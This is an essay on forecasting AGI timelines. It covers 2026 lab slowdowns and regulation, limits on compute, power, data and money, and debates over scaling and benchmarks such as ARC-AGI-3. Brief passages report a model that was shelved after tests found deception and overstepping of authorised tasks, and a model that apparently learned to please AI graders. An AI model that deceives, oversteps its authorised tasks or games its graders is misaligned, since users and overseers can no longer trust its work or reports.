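OpenAI made the first expensive decision when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The tests found more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited at most two months longer than planned. OpenAI gave up a finished product, which a company that cared only about speed would not have done, but the decision barely interrupted its releases.

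Financial pressure was similarly mixed. On September 29, Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported both, along with a leaked Anthropic prospectus that described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

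Anthropic's public filing followed on October 26. Under the structure it describes, ordinary shareholders have almost no control, as Fortune (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. A trust whose members may not directly hold the company's stock elects most of the board, and a single share held through the seven founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Investors who wanted Anthropic to speed up couldn't vote its leaders out, but they could still sell their shares, and the company needs their money to pay for data centres.

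The day after Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, Amodei announced what Anthropic had done. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, listed the measures:

- Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work.
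- It paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.
- It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, after moving dozens in earlier months.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones.

No accident at Anthropic prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and the shares rose about 8% in early trading (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

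A pause in general releases affects customers and revenue but does little to slow a company that uses its best models for its own research, as happens in AI 2027. The 14-day wait applies directly to that research, but it is short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which over six generations would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower end of the year or two he hopes to gain. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

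### Can the incentives bend?

These months offer real evidence that incentives can change. Two of the leading companies gave up time, products or staff though no law required it, and the heads of rival firms publicly endorsed the same principle. Accidents, employees' protests and the threat of regulation also create incentives, and in 2026 these worked against the commercial ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. Both companies have also let in outside evaluators, so later promises will be easier to check.

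The opposite reading is that developers are still racing, since new models kept appearing through November. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) quotes an outside group as saying that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic itself said it had passed its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so draws its competitors into both races. Amodei accepts part of this argument, saying that leading gives a company more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

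Anthropic has slowed down alone, which disproves the strongest form of the assumption, that no leading developer will ever do so. The evidence is still consistent with a weaker form, that no leading developer will knowingly give up its lead. Every voluntary delay so far has lasted weeks or a few months, about as long as the gaps between companies, which fits the rule of lead divided by enmity. Delays that short would push a 2028 forecast back by a few months at most. Anthropic has said it will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready, so its decision in January will be more informative if a rival has overtaken it by then.

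### Rules that would bind everyone

Executives who won't stop alone can sincerely ask for a rule that slows every company equally, because none of them would lose their place in the race. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

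The US government's first response was a voluntary one-page pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed on September 29. President Trump called it "morally binding". The pact sets out four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators. Basu summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", while Amodei, who signed it, called it "a start".

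*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 4, none of which had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to what Amodei asked for, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher.

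### Is there a race with China?

The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would continue developing AI. Amodei shares this worry and wants to keep restricting chip exports while seeking agreement on safety.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, thinks people overstate the race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national drive to reach superintelligence first, and that China's policy focused more on using AI throughout its economy. He also warned that American talk of a race could start one by persuading each government that the other will not stop. The 2013 model by Armstrong and his co-authors supports this concern, because in it a team cuts safety more the more it fears a rival's victory, whether or not the fear is justified.

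Chinese statements from November 2026 fit his view better than the idea that China will accept any risk to win. *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, 2026) reports that the country's economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. None of this commits a Chinese company to wait, and a government may still want to have a technology first even if it fears it.

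Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is entirely right, American companies would keep racing one another. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that these companies are a few months apart and that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. A leading company can only be as careful as its lead over its closest rival allows, and Anthropic's closest rival is American. A domestic law could therefore allow several months of caution without any treaty. To stay cautious for longer, the United States would need China's agreement or would have to accept losing its lead.

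The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, recommends in *AI 2040: Plan A* that the two countries agree to a verified slowdown instead of following the default path. Neither country would then lose its position by taking precautions, provided that each could detect a secret project in the other early enough to respond.

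## How long can compute, data and money keep growing?

Supplies of chips, electricity, data and money limit how fast developers can scale up AI. According to the research group Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Forecasters who extend this trend assume that developers can keep paying for the growth and that more compute will keep producing more capable models.

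### What extra compute buys

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that loss was roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11% (10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

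Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a more informative formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is". The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little data. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, *B* = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

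The paper's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data needs 100 times the compute. Its loss would be about 1.81, which is only 6% lower, but the avoidable part of the loss, the amount above 1.69, would be halved.

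Neither formula measures how useful a model is. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting commas and advertisements, which no customer would pay for. But a small improvement can also matter a great deal. An AI that gets each step of a job right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake 37% of the time. If its error rate halves, that rises to 61%, and the longest job it can complete half the time doubles from 69 steps to 138.

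### Are the returns too poor?

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the million-fold figure to argue that AI's impressive improvement came from an enormous increase in resources. The scaling laws that persuaded companies to build larger models actually describe very poor returns. If Ord is right, past progress is a bad guide to what will happen once resources grow more slowly.

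One reply is that the million-fold figure overstates the problem. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no *E*, so halving the loss would mean removing errors that no model could avoid. In the later formula, halving the avoidable part takes about 100 times the compute, which developers reach in three years if compute grows fivefold a year. Another reply is that reliability compounds over a long job, as in the example above, so steady falls in error can exponentially increase the length of job an AI can do.

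Defenders of scaling also point out that developers don't rely on raw compute alone. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, multiplies three annual growth factors: 1.5 for the computing power that a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. At that rate, effective compute grows a million-fold in six years.

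These replies show that scaling can be worthwhile, but they don't refute Ord's main point. They all assume that inputs keep growing exponentially, and one of the three factors is growth in spending. Genewein and colleagues also leave open whether abilities grow in proportion to effective compute or only by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase.

### Electric power

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four physical limits would allow by 2030.

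| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking the limits together, the researchers thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, roughly the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It is also 400 times Grok 4's, an increase that would take less than four years at the recent growth rate.

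They expected power to run short first. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times larger, but they expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together drew about 20 gigawatts on average at the time.

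Six gigawatts now looks much less extreme. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's total capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. Neither company could use all of that for one training run, because the capacity is spread across many sites and has other uses. Epoch AI estimates that AI's electricity is split roughly equally between training, experiments and running finished models.

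Individual data centers are growing quickly too. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest in operation, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at 946 megawatts. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and if that continues, one site will pass 6 gigawatts around the end of 2028. Power constraints haven't stopped this trend so far, though grid connections and local opposition could still delay particular projects.

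### Chips and the delays between them

Analysts often count chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. The 2024 analysis found that factories could make enough processors but were short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and of the equipment to package the two together. Its middle estimate was that one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a training run in 2030.

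Supply has grown fast enough to make that plausible. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Chip makers had sold a total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 780 million by the end of 2029, and a company would need an eighth of it for the run.

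The leading developers have been increasing their compute faster than the chip industry has grown by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI points out that this can't last. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total, they will have about 40% in two and a half years and over 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

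Adding chips also can't shorten every part of a training run. A model processes data through its layers one after another. Developers feed in the training data in batches, and each batch changes the parameters, so it has to finish before the next one starts. Signals between chips add a delay at every layer.

Epoch AI worked out where this "latency wall" lies. A model with 700 trillion parameters would need 14 quadrillion tokens of training data, or about 233 million batches of 60 million tokens. To finish in nine months, training could take only a tenth of a second per batch, which is enough for about 850 layers at 120 microseconds each. Such a run would take 6 × 10³¹ operations, 300 times the size that looked feasible for 2030, so developers will probably reach the other limits first.

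### Data, and models that make their own

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, 30 times as much as the largest known training set in 2024. A common rule is to use 20 tokens per parameter, so this would be enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion operations, or 7.5 × 10²⁸. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, developers would reach that amount in 2028. Images and video might add another 400 trillion tokens, though nobody knows how much they would help with reasoning.

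Reinforcement learning eases the data shortage because the model produces its own training material, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one. It works best in mathematics and coding, where a program can do the checking. But the 2024 analysis estimated that generating good enough training text would about double the compute needed to train a model.

Reinforcement learning also gave developers a one-time chance to scale up with little effect on the total training budget. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the budget and pretraining takes the rest, increasing reinforcement learning 100-fold only doubles the total. The next 100-fold increase would multiply the total by about 50. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning needed about 10,000 times more compute to produce the gain that a model got from thinking 100 times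 longer.

*Slowdown After 2028* raises the more basic doubt that reinforcement learning might mostly bring out abilities the model already had from pretraining. Recent results count against the strongest version of this claim. Genewein and colleagues list several, including an AI's proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid pushed by an outside force, can blow up in finite time. The AI could not have copied this proof from human text.

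Longer reasoning changes what developers need to build, because they pay for training once but for reasoning every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, a difference that comes largely from faster memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that a chip producing text spends more time moving data from memory than calculating, so faster memory raises output even if the processor is no faster. Memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

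Demand may be growing faster still. In May, Epoch AI estimated that token use was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce tokens 3.4-fold, although it called the comparison highly uncertain. Prices also suggest that demand is outpacing supply. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting compute had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% annually. A developer short of chips has to choose between serving customers and training the next model, so the size of the largest training run is now less informative for forecasters than it was in 2023.

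### Money

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so a 6-gigawatt site would cost about $230 billion. Five companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) do much of this building. The Next Web (2026) reported that analysts' consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July. Epoch AI expected worldwide AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of world output. FactSet (2026) expected the five companies alone to spend more than $690 billion in their 2026 financial years.

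The five companies' ordinary business can't pay for this spending much longer. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's estimate that their capital spending is growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. FactSet says all five are increasingly turning to debt, new shares and large leases.

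Investors have kept funding AI companies because AI revenue is growing very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. Some forecasters use such figures to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. Costs have also risen. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined cash burn at more than $30 billion a year.

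Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. This conclusion is convincing for the next year or two, but less so for 2030. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can't grow by taking compute from everyone else, quadrupling their compute each year would require total AI capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 gives $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. The world economy could afford that only if AI had already made it grow much faster.

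Spending could also stop growing sooner if investors lost confidence. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that all the main trends can continue until 2030, but lists investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons they might not. Investors are paying now for revenue they expect later, so one year of disappointing revenue could shrink the budget for the next generation of models even if the technology still worked.

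### What a slowdown around 2030 would do to a forecast

Progress would continue even if spending levelled off. Companies would keep buying chips, the chips would keep improving, and researchers would keep finding better algorithms. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year (1.5 from better chips × 3 from better algorithms) instead of 11.25-fold. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If the algorithmic factor fell from 3 to 2, effective compute would grow threefold a year.

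Nobody knows how much additional effective compute AGI needs, or whether compute alone is enough. The table shows when developers, starting from the end of 2026, would reach three possible amounts if any slowdown begins in January 2030.

| Increase needed | No slowdown | Spending stops growing | Algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 1 million-fold | 2032 | 2034 | 2035 |
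| 10 billion-fold | 2036 | 2040 | 2044 |

A slowdown doesn't change the forecast of someone who thinks AGI is close, but it adds eight years for someone who thinks AGI needs another 10 billion-fold increase. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic. It estimates that training compute will grow at a third or a quarter of its present speed after 2027–2029, so scaling that took about six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

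This helps explain why a forecast can have an early median and a very long tail, as Lifland's does. Developers are increasing effective compute at a rate they can't sustain for long, so each year before 2030 will probably bring more progress than each year after it. This could change if AI speeds up research enough to make algorithms improve faster. Otherwise, a forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 should spread the other 50% over decades, and should move her median much later if 2030 passes without AGI.

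## Can scaling the present kind of model reach AGI?

More effective compute leads to AGI only if developers' methods are good enough to turn it into general intelligence. In early 2025, most AI researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, doubted that they were: 76% of those who answered thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. About two-thirds of the 475 people surveyed were academics and 19% worked in companies (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder, the accompanying report identifies gaps in long-term planning, continuous learning, memory for past events, causal reasoning and understanding of physical reality.

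The survey records what people believed before the results of 2026. It also didn't ask whether today's methods could produce an AI that finds better methods.

### Two claims that sound alike

Hardly anyone now argues that making models bigger is enough to reach AGI. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the present recipe, which produces a model whose parameters no longer change, won't reach human-level AGI. They expect it to need some "evolutions", such as much longer memory and learning after training. They distinguish these from "paradigm shifts", such as a completely new architecture, which nobody can forecast.

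The case for present methods is that incremental improvements will be enough to reach AGI. Most past gains in algorithmic efficiency came from many small changes, and few breakthroughs were on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Large teams are already working on the known gaps in current models. AI can also become useful for research before it closes every gap, and a model that is good at AI research could help close the rest.

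The claim that scaling alone will not reach AGI is therefore much weaker than the claim that present methods cannot help find what is missing. Suppose someone gives scaling plus ordinary improvements a 20% chance of reaching AGI. If that fails, she gives the resulting AI a 50% chance of inventing whatever was missing. Her total is 20% + 0.8 × 50%, or 60%. She would agree with the majority in the AAAI survey and still think today's methods will probably lead to AGI, directly or indirectly.

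### Do models need too many examples?

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI series of tests, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that definition, a model with a thousand skills might still rank low if it needed an enormous number of examples to learn each one. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, gives the extreme case of DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II after 60,000 years of simulated play. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much.

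This objection makes the testable prediction that a person should need less experience than a model to learn a task new to both. The first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, used grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Larger models barely improved on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%. Chollet was right that more pretraining wouldn't be enough, but developers solved most of the puzzles by adding reasoning to the same kind of model.

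ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with a person. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, an AI that takes 100 steps where a person takes ten scores 1%, because the penalty is squared. People can solve every game, but the best models scored under 1% at launch.

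| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Chollet had argued that when models need elaborate software around them, the intelligence lies in the people who built the software. This is a fair objection to some results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia's software took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The objection is less convincing for OpenAI's adapter, which manages memory with features any developer can use. Even in the standard setup, scores rose from under 1% to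 70.3% in eight months.

The number of actions taken to finish a level is the most direct evidence on learning efficiency. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

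These results greatly weaken the claim that models can't learn something new from little experience. They don't show that training has become efficient, since Astra had first learned from far more text than anyone could read. The games are also small, with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it was being consistent when it declined to call Astra AGI.

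Skill at one kind of puzzle also doesn't guarantee skill at another. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a smaller model called Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of grid puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

Chollet may now disagree with the optimists more about the method than the date. If Summify's automatic summary of a 2026 interview is accurate, he expects AGI by 2030 but is looking for a more efficient route, in which AI searches for short programs that explain the data. He also attributes coding agents' success to automatic checks, such as software tests, and doubts that the agents have become better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

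### Do they understand how the world works?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that scaling up language models wouldn't lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He thinks they lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a person predict what an action will do. Without one, a system can repeat plans it has read but can't make a reliable plan for a new situation.

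Astra's notes from the ARC games contradict the strongest version of this. Astra recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next, using a compact shorthand it invented as it played. One note gives the turn number, the player's coordinates and the direction it faces, and records that it is carrying nothing. When testers also let Astra write code, it built a maze solver for one game, then added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened.

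Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic world models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result "extraordinarily vindicating". The result supports his view that world models are useful. But if Astra learned to build them through ordinary training, then present methods can produce what he thought was missing. Marcus pointed out that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so OpenAI might have added something new. He said the key question was how robust the ability is.

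A board game with fixed rules is also much simpler than a kitchen or a building site. Bouchard argues that AI can't yet learn from video as well as it learns from text, and that this is an unsolved research problem which more compute won't fix. Success at ARC-AGI-3 doesn't refute this argument. How much this weakness matters depends on the definition of AGI. A model could do most cognitive work without being able to load a dishwasher, but engineers, surgeons and architects also think with physical intuition.

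### Can they learn on the job?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the main obstacle is that models don't keep learning. A new employee may be of little use in the first month but very useful by the sixth, after learning what the boss likes, which mistakes matter and whom to ask. A language model's parameters stay the same after training, so unless someone saves notes for it, it starts each session as it started the last. Patel (2025) argued that this limitation, more than timid management, kept large companies from using AI to transform their work.

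In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added an argument based on what AI companies buy. They pay suppliers to build training exercises that teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this would make little sense if a human-like learner were close, since such a learner could pick up these skills at work. The argument is suggestive but not decisive, since a company might buy the exercises because they earn money now or because it isn't sure when a better learner will arrive.

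The newsletter Interconnects replied that Patel had described a systems problem. It argued that if the software gives a model the right records at the right moment, the model can adapt within its context, the text it is given to work from, without changing its parameters. It predicted that this would feel like rapid learning by about 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, added that once he works out how to get AI to do a task, the problem stays solved.

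Results from the two ARC-AGI-3 setups give this reply some support. Better memory management alone raised Astra's score by 37 percentage points, and with the adapter it scored 96.7% even without extra reasoning. But these games last hundreds of moves, while a job lasts years. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, notes that Astra loses the shorthand it invents after each game and can't build on it in the next. Patel's objection therefore still stands for long jobs, although answering it no longer seems certain to require a new kind of model.

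### Do they succeed only where a computer can check the answer?

The most serious remaining objection is that today's models excel mainly at work that a program can check. Such checks guide reinforcement learning and let users discard failed attempts. If a model solves a problem half the time and a program can recognise a correct answer, five independent attempts will produce at least one correct answer about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Without a check, the user has no good way to choose among the five answers.

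Models are less reliable than their best work suggests. Huxiu reports that Astra can do 12-hour tasks alone with a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks with an 80% success rate.

Mathematics has given the clearest successes. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, Genewein and colleagues list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, and hundreds of manuscripts that AI produced in a single batch. Many came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems.

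As recently as November 2025, Bouchard asked why language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field, and put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in 1,000. The proofs refute the claim about new ideas, which was an important reason for that estimate. They are much weaker evidence on checkability, because someone who holds that objection would expect AI to do best in mathematics.

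Large software rewrites have the same limitation as evidence. The list by Genewein and colleagues includes the conversion of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Such a job once took a team many months, and the conversion shows that AI can keep a huge piece of work consistent. But the old program defines what the new one should do, and its tests reveal many of the mistakes, so the conversion doesn't show that AI can decide what software to build. A study summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review all the code.

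Performance elsewhere is much more uneven. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, reported by TNW, Astra scored 61 on a broad index of abilities, the same as its predecessor. It gained about 80 points on long pieces of knowledge work, which means it would win 61% of direct comparisons with its predecessor. It lost about as many points on a set of tasks chosen for their economic importance. A model can evidently improve greatly on unfamiliar puzzles while getting worse at some ordinary office work.

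When no program can judge an answer, developers can have another AI grade it, and the model may learn to please the grader. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted. He thought it was very good at producing answers that an AI grader would rate highly.

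Researchers have also let AI run small businesses, where nobody sets the problem in advance. One AI-managed shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months, according to Huxiu, after it fell behind on rent and carelessly approved staff leave. This is only one shop, and many new shops run by people also lose money. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between clean and messy work. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who reviewed such experiments in 2026, considers this gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

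Marcus's response to Astra was similar. He called it a genuine advance, but expected it to do best in fields with checkable answers and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The evidence so far fits that prediction.

AI built with present methods might still find better ones, because much of AI research is checkable. Someone who invents a new training method can try it on a small model and measure the loss. AI has already found better algorithms in this way, including faster ones for multiplying matrices, the main operation in training a model. A method for learning on the job would be harder to test, since its benefits might take months to appear and might not carry over to a larger model. Choosing which ideas deserve an expensive experiment also takes judgement.

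### What results would count against each side

Leading models did badly on each new ARC-AGI test until developers caught up, which took about five years for the first version, little more than a year for the second and six months for the third. If the next version is truly different and leading models using the standard setup match people on the day it appears, little evidence will remain for Chollet's objection.

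Testing Patel's claim about continual learning would take a longer trial. An employer could give a model and several new recruits the same job for six months, with no retraining by the developer. If the model's mistakes fell as quickly as the recruits', Patel would be wrong. To test whether AI needs a program to check its work, researchers could have AI manage 50 shops and people manage another 50 with the same budgets. If the AI's shops did as well after two years, it would be hard to argue that AI needs such a program.

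Sarma and colleagues propose that people with long timelines should revise them if AI either completes software projects of several weeks by itself or automates more than half of AI research. The Bun conversion came close to the first, although an engineer supervised it. The second would be stronger evidence, because research includes choosing problems as well as solving them.

Optimists about scaling should lose confidence if the next two generations of models use far more effective compute and set new records in mathematics and coding but barely improve at open-ended work. They should also lose confidence if developers still have to build separate training exercises for each occupation. These results would vindicate those who say scaling isn't enough. Supporting the stronger claim, that AI built with present methods can't discover what is missing, would also require AI to do most of the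 research at leading companies for several years without closing the gaps that researchers named in 2025. A single AI-invented method that let models learn on the job as people do would be strong evidence against that claim.

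## How do forecasters put a date on automated AI research?

An AI that could do AI research might find whatever present methods lack, so forecasters put a lot of work into predicting when it will arrive. Most start with the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, because coding is the easiest part of research to measure. They choose a measure of ability, extend its trend, and decide what value would amount to full automation, which is the hardest step to defend.

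### How METR measures time horizon

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a time of two hours. A model then tries each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. One way to write it is

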